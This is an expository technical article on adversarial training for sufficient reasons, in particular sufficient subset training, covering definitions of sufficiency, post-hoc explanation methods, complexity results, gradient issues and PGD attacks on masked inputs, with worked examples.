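# Adversarial Training for Sufficient Reasons in Input Attribution

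## Sufficient reasons and the difficulty of finding them after training

Adversarial training for sufficient reasons is a group of machine-learning methods for building neural networks that give a short explanation with each prediction, which anyone can test. The explanation identifies a small part of the input, such as a few dozen pixels of a photograph, and claims that the prediction will stay the same if those pixels keep their values and the others change within stated limits. A set of pixels for which this is true is called a *sufficient reason* for the prediction. To make such claims true, these methods alter the other pixels during training in the ways most likely to change the prediction, and adjust the network until the prediction stays the same. The central example is sufficient subset training, which Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) introduced in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining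 Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*. Earlier methods mostly looked for sufficient reasons after training.

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes $n$ numbers, the input features, and returns a score for each of several classes. It predicts the class with the highest score. In an image the features are usually pixels, and in a text they are words or pieces of words (tokens). *Input attribution* is the attempt to trace a single prediction back to the features behind it. Many attribution methods give every feature a number. LIME, for instance, fits a linear formula to the classifier's behaviour near the input and returns the weights. A sufficient reason instead consists of a set of features and a condition, without weights, and some evidence suggests that people apply it more accurately. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) reports a study in which 26 students predicted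 how a model would answer new questions about a picture and could decline when unsure. On one picture, students who had seen a single sufficient condition were right in 93% of the cases they attempted, against 57.5% for students who had seen LIME weights. They also attempted far fewer cases (about 32% against 72%), which is arguably an advantage, because a condition makes it clear when it does not apply.

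### What "sufficient" means

For an input $x$, the *retained subset* $S$ is the set of features that an explanation keeps at their actual values, and the *complement* $\bar S$ is the set of remaining features. One tests the explanation by running the classifier on a *mixed input* $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$, which takes the retained features from $x$ and the complement from another input $z$. Bassan and colleagues sort the existing definitions of sufficiency by which inputs $z$ the test must cover.

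In a toy example, a classifier receives a picture of four pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It outputs "top" if the two upper pixels together are brighter than the two lower ones, and "bottom" otherwise. The upper pixels have brightness 0.9 and 0.7 and the lower ones 0.2 and 0.1, so the output is "top" (1.6 against 0.3). The retained subset is the upper-left pixel (0.9) alone.

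*Baseline sufficiency* uses one fixed $z$, the baseline, which stands for missing information:

$$\arg\max_j f(x_S; z_{\bar S})_j = \arg\max_j f(x)_j .$$

The upper-left pixel is sufficient with an all-black baseline, because the upper row sums to 0.9 and the lower row to 0, but it is not sufficient with an all-white baseline, because the sums become 1.9 and 2. Sufficiency can therefore depend on the baseline, and there is only sometimes a natural choice. Black makes sense for handwritten digits on a black background, and some language models have a special MASK token that already stands for a missing word.

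*Probabilistic sufficiency* draws the complement at random from a distribution $\mathcal D$ and asks that the prediction hold with high probability:

$$\Pr_{z\sim\mathcal D}\big[\arg\max_j f(z)_j = \arg\max_j f(x)_j \;\big|\; z_S = x_S\big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

If the other three pixels of the toy picture take independent random values between 0 and 1, the answer stays "top" about 78% of the time. The upper-left pixel is therefore a sufficient reason at a 75% threshold but not at 95%.

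*Robust sufficiency* allows no exceptions. The prediction has to hold for every $z$ in a region around $x$:

$$\forall z \in B_p^{\varepsilon}(x):\ \arg\max_j f(x_S; z_{\bar S})_j = \arg\max_j f(x)_j, \qquad B_p^{\varepsilon}(x) = \{z : \|x-z\|_p \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The $\varepsilon$-ball $B_p^{\varepsilon}(x)$ is the set of all inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and its contents depend on how distance is measured. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, while the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which matters most for images, is the size of the largest single change. An $\ell_\infty$ ball of size 0.1 therefore contains every picture in which no pixel has changed by more than 0.1, including those in which every pixel has changed by that much. In the toy picture, the most damaging change darkens the upper-right pixel by $\varepsilon$ and brightens both lower pixels by $\varepsilon$,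 so the answer remains "top" as long as $1.6-\varepsilon > 0.3+2\varepsilon$, or $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.43. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the answer is guaranteed only because the retained pixel is fixed. If that pixel could also change, the comparison could become 0.8 against 1.1, and the answer would flip.

The same pixel has thus both passed and failed, depending on what happened to the other three. The claim that a set of features is sufficient has no definite meaning unless it specifies how the remaining features vary.

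### The smallest subset, and subsets from which nothing can go

The whole input is a sufficient reason under any of the definitions, but a useless one, so researchers look for small subsets, in one of two senses. A *subset-minimal* sufficient reason contains no smaller sufficient reason. A sufficient reason is *cardinally minimal* if no sufficient reason for the input has fewer features.

Suppose a classifier answers "yes" if pixel 1 is bright, or if pixels 2 and 3 are both bright. In a picture where all three are bright, $\{2,3\}$ is subset-minimal when the complement can take any value, because neither pixel suffices without the other. But it is not cardinally minimal, because $\{1\}$ is also sufficient and is smaller. Every cardinally minimal subset is also subset-minimal.

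For robust sufficiency, *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a simple procedure that finds a subset-minimal reason. It starts with every feature retained and goes through the features once, releasing each in turn and checking whether any allowed change to the released features now alters the prediction. If so, it puts the feature back; otherwise, it leaves the feature free. The check needs a verifier, a program that either proves that no such change exists or finds one, and the procedure calls it at most once per feature. The result depends on the order in which features are released. In the example above, releasing pixel 1 first leads to $\{2,3\}$, while releasing pixels 2 and 3 first leads to $\{1\}$. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), most methods with proofs for neural networks work this way and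 achieve only the weaker kind of minimality.

One pass is enough because robust sufficiency is *monotone*, meaning that a sufficient subset stays sufficient when more features are retained, since fewer features are left to vary. Baseline sufficiency is not monotone. Restoring one more feature's true value can change the prediction, and replacing two features with their baseline values can preserve a prediction that replacing either one alone would change. Probabilistic sufficiency is not monotone either, and Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) trace much of its difficulty to this in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. Finding a subset-minimal probabilistic sufficient reason is NP-hard (explained below) even for a single decision tree.

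### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

The robust definition is closely related to *adversarial examples*, which are inputs very near an ordinary input, often too near for a person to see the difference, that the network labels differently. Formally, an adversarial example for $x$ is an $x'$ with $\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon$ and a different prediction. A subset is robustly sufficient exactly when fixing it leaves no adversarial example in the ball. Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with three features, where the classifier answers 1 if $0 < x_1 < 2$ and $4x_1 \ge x_2 + x_3$. The input is $(1,1,1)$ and the changes may add up to at most 1. Moving $x_1$ to 0 or 2 flips the answer. If $x_1$ stays at 1, no permitted change to the other two features flips it, so $\{1\}$ is a robust sufficient reason.

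The standard way to make a network resist adversarial examples is to train on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a minimum over the network's weights $\theta$ of a maximum over perturbations $\eta$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\Big],$$

where $y$ is the correct label and the loss $L$ measures how wrong the network is. The inner maximum is an attack: for the current weights, find the allowed change that hurts most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked inputs instead of the clean ones. The two alternate, batch after batch. For the inner step Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves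 it.

PGD solves the inner problem only approximately, so it can miss a worse perturbation, and withstanding it does not prove that a network is robust. Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, which suggests that attackers who rely on gradients will rarely do much better. Their best networks stayed above 89% accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 46% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) against the strongest attacks they tried. Ordinary adversarial training lets the attack change every pixel, but training for sufficient reasons keeps the retained subset fixed and attacks only the remaining pixels.

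### Searching a finished network

The older approach does not change how the model is trained and instead searches for an explanation afterward. Bassan and colleagues compare their method with three such *post-hoc* methods, which differ in their search procedures and their definitions of sufficiency.

Anchors, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, looks for probabilistic sufficient reasons and builds them from the bottom up, starting with an empty rule and considering every rule that adds one feature. For each candidate it estimates the *precision*, the share of random mixed inputs on which the prediction stays the same. It keeps the ten most precise candidates for the next round, so that it can recover from a bad early choice. Estimating every precision accurately would take too many runs of the network, so Anchors keeps sampling for the current best candidate and its closest competitor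 until their confidence intervals separate. A rule counts as an anchor once its precision is above 95% with high confidence, and the method returns the anchor it has found that applies to the most inputs. This tends to favour short rules but does not guarantee the shortest. On images, Anchors works with patches (superpixels) instead of pixels, and it varies the complement by laying a different photograph over it.

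*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) describes sufficient input subsets (SIS), a top-down method that replaces missing features with a baseline, their average over the data. A subset is sufficient if the network's score for the class stays above a chosen threshold when all other features are masked this way. Starting from the full input, the algorithm tries masking each remaining feature in turn, permanently masks the one whose loss lowers the score least, and repeats until every feature is masked. It then restores features in reverse order until the score clears the threshold. It masks every feature first because the score can fall below the threshold and recover as more features are removed. The algorithm then masks the subset it has found and searches the remaining features for another, which yields separate sufficient subsets for the same prediction.

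Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single feature from a subset that SIS returns drops the score below the threshold, and that the subset is the smallest sufficient one the search visited. A smaller sufficient subset may still exist elsewhere or, because baseline sufficiency is not monotone, inside the returned one. The number of network evaluations grows with the square of the number of features. The first pass of feature removal takes 307,720 evaluations for an image of 28 by 28 pixels and would take about 1.26 billion for one of 224 by 224, so in practice one has to coarsen the input.

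Gradient search is the name that Bassan and colleagues give to a technique from Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. It replaces the yes-or-no choice for each pixel with a dial. A mask $m$ gives every pixel a value between 0 (fully replaced) and 1 (fully kept), where the replacement is a constant colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the image. Because the network's score changes smoothly with the mask, gradient descent can adjust all the dials together, typically over 300 steps. In what Fong and Vedaldi call the preservation game, the mask minimises

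$$\lambda \|m\|_1 - f_c(\Phi(x;m)),$$

where $\Phi(x;m)$ is the masked image, $f_c$ the score of the class in question, and $\lambda$ the price of keeping pixels. (A mirror-image deletion game looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the score.) The result depends on $\lambda$, which has no obviously right value. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) describes a variant without it: fix the mask's area, find the smooth mask of that area with the highest score, and then take the smallest area whose score reaches a given level. In either version someone has to cut the dials off at some value to obtain a retained subset, and the objective contains nothing to ensure that the prediction survives the cut.

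None of the three methods tests the worst case. Anchors samples replacement values, while SIS and gradient search use fixed or simple ones, so a subset that any of them returns may still fail under an attack on the rest of the input.

### How hard the smallest subset is to find

Could a better algorithm simply find the smallest sufficient reason? In general, almost certainly not. Bassan and colleagues study the question "does this prediction have a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features?" for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Barceló and colleagues (in 2020) and Wäldchen and colleagues (in 2021) had proved similar results for binary inputs. The newer theorem covers continuous inputs as well and adds the baseline case:

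| Kind of sufficiency | Complexity of the question | What checking one proposed subset involves |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | NP-complete | one run of the network |
| Robust | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | proving that no allowed change flips the prediction |
| Probabilistic | NP$^{PP}$-hard | weighing all random fillings of the complement |

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a correct "yes" has evidence that is quick to check, however long it takes to find. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nearly all computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves every instance of them in reasonable time. $\Sigma_2^P$ contains problems with one more layer, of the form "there is a subset such that for every change the prediction holds". Checking whether a given subset is safe is itself hard, and even if each check were instant, finding a safe subset would still be an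 NP-type search. NP$^{PP}$ has a similar structure, but the check amounts to counting, because one must decide whether enough of the astronomically many possible fillings leave the prediction unchanged. A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as anything in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class.

The proof for the baseline case starts from satisfiability, the problem of whether some setting of true and false makes a given logical formula true. It uses a network with one pixel per variable that outputs 1 when the formula is true and also when every pixel is 1. The task is to find a sufficient reason for the all-white picture with an all-black baseline. In each mixed input, the retained pixels represent true variables and the rest represent false ones. A sufficient reason smaller than the full picture therefore exists exactly when the formula has a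 solution other than the all-true setting, which one can test beforehand. Even an algorithm that only decided whether such a reason exists would solve satisfiability.

Finding a subset close to the smallest is not much easier. Bassan and colleagues state that for any $\gamma > 0$ it is NP-hard to approximate the smallest baseline or probabilistic sufficient reason within a factor $n^{1-\gamma}$, and $\Sigma_2^P$-hard to approximate the smallest robust one within $n^{1/2-\gamma}$. Returning the entire input is never off by more than a factor of $n$ (if the smallest subset has at least one feature), so the baseline bound means that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much better approximation. Their argument for this bound uses the problem of finding the largest clique in a graph. It has a gap because the sufficient subset corresponds to the vertices outside the clique, and a simple method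 approximates their number within a factor of two. The bound is still correct, and it follows from the construction above if we add a large number of pixels that the formula ignores. A tiny subset still suffices if the formula has a solution, but only the full picture does if it has none, so an approximation good enough to tell these cases apart would again solve satisfiability. For the probabilistic case, Bassan, Huang and Katz report the stronger result that even under very simple assumptions, no bounded approximation is possible for explanations of single predictions.

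These theorems concern the worst case over all networks, and their proofs use networks that encode logical formulas. The problem may be much easier for a network trained on photographs. The difficulty disappears when features don't interact, as in additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature. For these models, *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* describes algorithms that find the smallest robust sufficient reason with a number of verifier calls that grows only linearly. As Bassan and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems also put no bound on the running time of heuristics such as Anchors or SIS. A heuristic can be arbitrarily fast, but then it cannot guarantee that its answer is near the smallest on every network.

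### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

The other difficulty, which would remain even with unlimited computing power, is that all three post-hoc methods judge a subset by the network's output on mixed inputs. These inputs are *off-distribution*, meaning they resemble nothing in the training data. An example is a dog's face surrounded by flat grey or by parts of an unrelated photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the problem with an image network's prediction of "beagle". The anchor consists of parts of the dog, and the network remains more than 90% confident when those parts are placed underwater, in the sky or on a human body. They call these pictures "admittedly bizarre". The network may recognise beagles by those parts and ignore the rest, or its output on such a montage may be close to an accident and a poor guide to how it handles ordinary photographs.

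Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain why this matters. An earlier argument held that one cannot tell whether a prediction changed because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues find that unconvincing for a single trained network, because replacing the features changed the prediction and there is nothing further to determine. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data, but on inputs far from the data, the output depends heavily on things nobody meant to ask about, such as the random starting weights. They imagine a language network trained to judge the sentiment of single words. If a MASK token replaces the word, every explanation depends on the network's output for MASK, which never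 occurred in training, so the network learned nothing about it from the data.

A sufficiency claim is still true if the prediction holds on the mixed input, but it is weaker evidence that the network relies on these features. A strange background may preserve the label even when the network does not rely on them, or change it even when the network does.

Searching for *small* subsets probably makes things worse, because the search tries many odd inputs and keeps those that happen to produce the desired output. Fong and Vedaldi saw this in the deletion game. In one image the optimiser drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it added sharp artificial edges to the sky instead of removing a pole as intended. Both changes lowered the score. They used blurred replacements, smoother masks and small random shifts to keep the search away from the worst artefacts, but these measures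 still leave the network untrained on partial images.

The alternative is to train the network on partly masked inputs, so that such inputs are no longer outside its training distribution. Hase and colleagues did this for text, choosing the retained subsets at random. Bassan and colleagues object that random choice leaves open which features to mask and how many, and may mask features the prediction needs. In sufficient subset training, the network learns a second output alongside its prediction, and this output selects the features to mask.

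## How a network learns to select its own sufficient subset

A network built with sufficient subset training (SST) has two outputs, which Bassan and colleagues write as $h(x) = (h_1(x), h_2(x))$. The prediction output $h_1$ gives the usual class scores. The explanation output $h_2$ gives every input feature a *selection score* between 0 and 1, and the features with high scores form the retained subset. Both outputs share the same hidden layers, so the network produces the prediction and the explanation in a single run. Almost any classifier can take the extra output. For images, Bassan and colleagues used a small network with two hidden layers (for MNIST) and two sizes of ResNet, a standard image architecture. For text, they used the language model BERT.

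In one variant, each score covered a patch of 2 by 2 pixels instead of a single pixel. The explanations grew from 1.42% to 4.26% of the image on MNIST and from 12.99% to 22.93% on CIFAR-10, though Bassan and colleagues did not retune the settings for patches.

### One training step

A training step runs the network twice on each example. The *clean pass* takes the original input $x$ and returns a prediction and $n$ selection scores. Each score comes from a sigmoid, $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, which turns any number $a$ into a value between 0 and 1. A threshold $\tau$ then makes a yes-or-no choice for each feature:

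$$S = \{\, i : h_2(x)_i \ge \tau \,\}.$$

Next, the training program builds the mixed input $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$, filling the complement with a fixed baseline, with random values, or with the result of a PGD attack, depending on the kind of sufficiency wanted. The *masked pass* runs the network on this mixed input to see whether the prediction holds. Finally, the program computes a combined loss and adjusts all the weights to lower it:

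$$L = L_{pred} + \lambda L_{faith} + \xi L_{card}.$$

The *prediction loss* is the cross-entropy between the clean prediction and the correct label, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. On its own, this loss trains an ordinary classifier and does not constrain the selection scores.

The *faithfulness loss* is also a cross-entropy, but it compares the masked prediction with the class that the network itself chose in the clean pass:

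$$L_{faith} = L_{CE}\big(h_1(x_S; z_{\bar S}),\ \arg\max_j h_1(x)_j\big).$$

The target is the network's own answer, so when the network mistakes a cat for a dog, it learns to find a sufficient reason for "dog". This is the right target for explaining what the network does, but a network that confidently gave the same answer to every input would have almost no faithfulness loss, whatever subset it chose. The prediction loss prevents this by penalizing wrong answers.

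The *cardinality loss* is the sum of the selection scores, $L_{card} = \|h_2(x)\|_1$. Minimizing it alone drives every score to zero. The loss only approximates the size of the subset $S$. When $\tau$ is 0.5, a feature with a score of 0.49 adds almost as much to the loss as one with a score of 0.51, although only the second is in $S$. Raising a selected feature's score from 0.51 to 0.99 also increases the loss without changing the explanation.

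Without the cardinality loss, the easiest solution is to retain everything, which is always sufficient. When the loss has a very high weight, the best solution is to retain nothing, so the masked pass receives only whatever fills the complement. If that is a blank image, the network cannot recover the original prediction from it. Under a bounded attack, however, an empty subset is correct for any input that has no adversarial example within the bound.

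### A worked example

The four-pixel picture from the previous section has upper pixels of brightness 0.9 and 0.7 and lower pixels of brightness 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose the network's two class scores are the sums of the two rows, and it converts their difference $d$ into a probability for "top" of $1/(1+e^{-d})$. In the clean pass, $d$ is 1.3, so the probability of "top" is 0.79. Since "top" is the correct label, the prediction loss is 0.241.

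Suppose also that the selection scores are 0.8 and 0.4 for the upper pixels and 0.3 and 0.1 for the lower ones. With $\tau = 0.5$, the subset $S$ contains only the upper-left pixel. An attack of size 0.4 on the other three darkens the upper-right pixel to 0.3 and brightens the lower ones to 0.6 and 0.5. The rows now sum to 1.2 and 1.1, so the probability of "top" falls to 0.52 and the faithfulness loss is 0.644. The cardinality loss is $0.8+0.4+0.3+0.1 = 1.6$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\xi = 0.3$, the combined loss is $0.241 + 0.644 + 0.3 \times 1.6 = 1.365$.

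Scores of 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 would produce the same subset and lower the combined loss to 1.035. The table gives the lowest possible combined loss for subsets of each size, with the classifier held fixed.

| Retained pixels | Faithfulness loss | Total at $\xi=0.1$ | Total at $\xi=0.3$ | Total at $\xi=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (prediction flips) | 0.854 | 1.095 | 1.095 | **1.095** |
| upper left | 0.644 | 0.935 | 1.035 | 1.135 |
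| both upper | 0.474 | 0.815 | **1.015** | 1.215 |
| both upper, lower left | 0.341 | 0.732 | 1.032 | 1.332 |
| all four | 0.241 | **0.682** | 1.082 | 1.482 |

The loss is lowest for the full set when $\xi$ is below about 0.20, for two pixels when $\xi$ is between about 0.20 and 0.42, and for the empty set above that. At $\xi = 0.3$, two pixels give a lower loss than one, even though one is sufficient, because cross-entropy keeps falling as confidence grows, even after the prediction is safe. A perfect optimiser would therefore return the subset with the best trade-off between confidence and size at the chosen $\xi$, which is not necessarily the smallest sufficient reason.

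### Settings and the price of a feature

Bassan and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ at 1 and $\tau$ at 0.5 and searched only over $\xi$ and the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. They tried seven values of $\xi$ for images, from $10^{-5}$ down to $10^{-11}$, and five for text, from $10^{-4}$ down to $10^{-8}$. They chose the best run based on a combination of accuracy, faithfulness and explanation size. With robust masking, the selected values of $\xi$ were $10^{-7}$ for MNIST, $10^{-8}$ for CIFAR-10 and $10^{-9}$ for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

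On MNIST, with an all-black baseline, larger values of $\xi$ gave smaller subsets that were less often sufficient. The selected run retained 23.69% of the pixels, and its subsets were sufficient for 96.52% of test images.

The same trade-off appeared when Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, applied the method to an LSTM, a type of network that reads sequences. The LSTM predicted the next event in a business process from a log of earlier events, and the training filled the complement with random values. On support tickets from an Italian software company, the best run from a search over $\xi$ between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-10}$ gave sufficient explanations in 41% of cases, with 16 feature values on average. When the search was limited to $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-10}$, these figures rose to 74% and 23, but prediction accuracy fell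 from 80% to 73%. Bassan, Gur and colleagues note that lower values of $\xi$ also lead to fewer empty explanations, so the empty-set solution does occur in practice.

At the other extreme, as $\xi$ approached zero on MNIST, the explanation size settled at 50% of the image instead of rising toward 100%. Bassan and colleagues attribute this to the random starting weights. Before training, a sigmoid output is about as likely to be above 0.5 as below it, so the initial subset is an arbitrary half of the pixels. Half an image is probably enough to recognise a digit, and with almost no cardinality loss the weights of the explanation output "remain nearly unchanged throughout training". If so, the faithfulness loss changed the selection very little in these runs, which raises the question of whether it can change it at all.

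### How a gradient could pass through the threshold

Networks learn by backpropagation, which works backward from the loss and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect it. Let $s_i$ be the selection score of feature $i$, and let $m_i$ be 1 if $s_i \ge \tau$ and 0 otherwise. Each feature of the mixed input is then $\tilde x_i = m_i x_i + (1-m_i) z_i$. For given replacement values $z$, the effect of a score on the faithfulness loss is

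$$\frac{\partial L_{faith}}{\partial s_i} = \frac{\partial L_{faith}}{\partial \tilde x_i}\,(x_i - z_i)\,\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial s_i}.$$

The last factor, the derivative of $m_i$ with respect to the score, is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite. Raising a score from 0.3 to 0.31, for example, leaves $m_i$ at 0. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) point out in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* that gradients can never flow through such a unit. The cardinality loss avoids this problem because it uses the scores directly, so with plain backpropagation, only this loss would train the weights leading from the shared layers to the scores. The faithfulness loss would still change the scores indirectly by training the shared layers, but nothing would steer those changes toward better subsets.

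One way around this, analysed by Bengio and colleagues, is to make the choice random, which here would mean keeping each feature with a probability equal to its score. The average loss then changes smoothly with the scores. To estimate its gradient, one multiplies the loss by the difference between the actual choice (1 or 0) and the probability. The estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. They also describe a cruder method, the *straight-through estimator*, which makes the hard choice in the forward pass but ignores it in the backward pass, copying the gradient across unchanged. According to *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), some researchers now use the name for replacing the missing derivative with a constant, typically 1, and others for a more careful approximation derived for units that switch on at random. *Training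 single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026) still describes such estimators as a widely used heuristic. Another option is to make the selector itself differentiable, as Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) did in REFER, a method for highlighting the words behind a text classifier's decision.

In the toy picture, the attack changes the upper-right pixel from 0.7 to 0.3. With the constant derivative, the straight-through gradient on that pixel's score is $-0.475 \times 0.4 = -0.19$, so training would raise the score. The gradient is the same for both lower pixels. The cardinality loss pushes every score down with strength $\xi$. At $\xi = 0.1$ the faithfulness loss would outweigh it and add pixels to the subset, but at $\xi = 0.3$ the cardinality loss would be stronger and lower these three scores.

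Bassan and colleagues do not state which rule they used, if any, but they released their code in the ICLR25 folder of IBM's SAX repository, and the backward pass in that code would show the answer. The follow-up on business processes does not state a rule either. The published results give only indirect, conflicting evidence.

### What the reported sizes suggest

The 50% result on MNIST is weaker evidence than it looks, because most pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are already black. When they are replaced with black, the factor $x_i - z_i$ is zero, so even a straight-through gradient would not change their scores.

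A run on CIFAR-10 is harder to explain. Bassan and colleagues filled the complement with random values from the whole pixel range. The average explanation was 50.75% of the image, but only 15.95% of the subsets were sufficient, compared with the roughly 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The arbitrary half was clearly not enough, so the faithfulness loss must have stayed high, and a working gradient should have added more pixels to the subset. The gradient may have existed but been too noisy to help.

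Subset sizes also ended near one half on two text datasets when random words filled the complement: 49.7% for film reviews (IMDB) and 53.69% for sentence pairs (SNLI). With BERT's MASK token as the filling, the sizes were 28.96% and 39%. Bassan and colleagues suggest that random words are a harder test and so require larger subsets. But the scores may also not have moved far from their starting values, because the selected $\xi$ was ten times smaller in the random-word runs ($10^{-7}$ against $10^{-6}$) and training lasted only three passes through the data for IMDB and one for SNLI.

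The tiny values of $\xi$ are probably the best evidence that the cardinality loss acts almost alone on the selection layer. At the start of training on MNIST, 784 scores of about 0.5 add up to a cardinality loss of 392, which $\xi = 10^{-7}$ reduces to about 0.00004, while the prediction loss for ten classes begins near 2.3. Yet explanations in this setting shrank from about half the image to 1.42%. The likely reason is that the optimiser, Adam, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. A weight that receives only tiny gradients therefore still moves at nearly full speed, unless the gradients fall below a small constant in the formula, usually $10^{-8}$. For a score near 0.5, the gradient from the cardinality loss just before the sigmoid is $\xi/4$. This is above the constant at $\xi = 10^{-7}$ but far below it at $10^{-11}$, where the weights would move at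 roughly one four-thousandth of full speed and the subset would stay near 50%. If the selection layer also received a straight-through gradient from the faithfulness loss, that gradient would normally be thousands of times larger and would outweigh the one from the cardinality loss.

The main evidence on the other side comes from a test of the threshold. Bassan and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 network with nine values of $\tau$, using random values for the complement:

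| $\tau$ | Share of image retained (%) | Subsets that stayed sufficient (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.96 | 73.88 | +0.39 |
| 0.2 | 5.81 | 81.22 | −0.61 |
| 0.3 | 2.55 | 81.26 | −0.23 |
| 0.4 | 9.80 | 84.68 | −1.57 |
| 0.5 | 9.08 | 87.54 | −0.09 |
| 0.6 | 12.26 | 88.32 | −1.62 |
| 0.7 | 11.80 | 96.44 | −1.79 |
| 0.8 | 12.63 | 86.97 | −2.08 |
| 0.9 | 6.65 | 86.43 | −1.24 |

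If the scores start near 0.5, hardly any features pass a threshold of 0.9 before training, but 6.65% passed it by the end. The cardinality loss only pushes scores down, so something else must have raised these. Bassan and colleagues conclude that the network adapts its scores to the threshold, which would require some signal from the faithfulness loss. But the shared layers could also have raised the scores. As the network learns to classify, the activations in those layers can grow, and even an untrained explanation output would then produce more extreme scores in both directions.

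Oddly, the subsets also mostly grew as the threshold $\tau$ rose. Every retained feature adds at least $\tau$ to the cardinality loss, so a higher threshold should lead to smaller subsets. Faithfulness rises by eight points between $\tau = 0.6$ and 0.7 and drops by more than nine at 0.8, and the results include no repeated runs to show how much of this is chance. The default of 0.5 looks reasonable, with almost no loss of accuracy, but the table can't establish that it is better than nearby values.

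Whichever rule the code uses, the gradient of the faithfulness loss reaches the classifier unobstructed. Training can make a subset sufficient by choosing better features or by changing the network until the features already chosen are enough. Changing the network requires only ordinary backpropagation, and under robust masking it amounts to adversarial training on the features outside the subset.

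## The adversarial attack on the features left out

Robust masking uses PGD to search for the most damaging values of the complement within $\varepsilon$ of the original ones. With the mask $m$ from the clean pass (1 for retained features, 0 for the others), the attack first adds a random change $u_i$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to each feature of the complement:

$$\tilde x^{(0)} = x + (1-m)\odot u .$$

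It then repeats the following step a fixed number of times:

$$\tilde x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{B_\infty^{\varepsilon}(x)}\Big(\tilde x^{(k)} + \alpha\,(1-m)\odot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\tilde x} L_{CE}\big(h_1(\tilde x^{(k)}), y\big)\Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\tilde x}$ shows how a small change in each feature affects the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every feature gets the same step size $\alpha$. Multiplying by $1-m$ feature by feature ($\odot$) sets the change on retained features to zero. The projection $\Pi$ moves any feature that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ back to that limit. After the last step, the result goes into the masked pass.

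Bassan and colleagues write this rule without the factor $1-m$ and with the projection only around the old point. Taken literally, this would also move the retained pixels and could end outside the ball, but they state that the attack perturbs only the complement.

In the four-pixel picture, suppose the network keeps the upper-left pixel, $\varepsilon$ is 0.4 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The random start changes the upper-right pixel by +0.1, the lower-left by −0.2 and the lower-right by +0.3. Each step then darkens the upper-right pixel by 0.1 and brightens the lower two by 0.1. The lower-right pixel reaches its limit of +0.4 after one step, and the projection holds it there. The upper-right pixel reaches its limit of −0.4 after five steps, and the lower-left reaches +0.4 after six. The three pixels then have the worst possible values, which are the 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 from the worked example.

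The directions never change in this example because the class scores are simple sums. In a real network, they change as the input moves, so the attack has to recompute the gradient at every step. A single large step takes much less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that for large $\varepsilon$, networks trained on one-step attacks overfitted to that narrow set of examples and had no resistance to PGD.

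### How close this is to ordinary adversarial training

If the retained subset is empty, the formula becomes the usual attack on every pixel. On MNIST, the trained network retains 1.42% of the image, or about 11 of 784 pixels, so the attack can change the other 773. By the end of training, robust masking on MNIST is therefore almost the same as ordinary adversarial training, with an added loss on the clean image. On CIFAR-10, the attack can change about 87% of the image.

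Mądry and colleagues justify training on attacked inputs with Danskin's theorem. If an attack finds the worst point in a fixed set of inputs, the gradient of the loss at that point with respect to the weights is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. The theorem requires a smooth network and an exact maximum, and real training has neither, but the attacked loss fell steadily in their experiments. Under robust masking, the set of inputs also depends on the weights, because they determine which pixels stay fixed. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the retained subset unchanged, so the argument still supports this way of training the classifier. But because the argument assumes the current subset is fixed, it can't be used to choose a better one.

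### The attack and the loss can have different targets

The attack raises the loss against the correct label $y$, but the faithfulness loss uses the network's own clean prediction as its target. The two targets differ only when that prediction is wrong, and the attack can then make the subset look better than it is.

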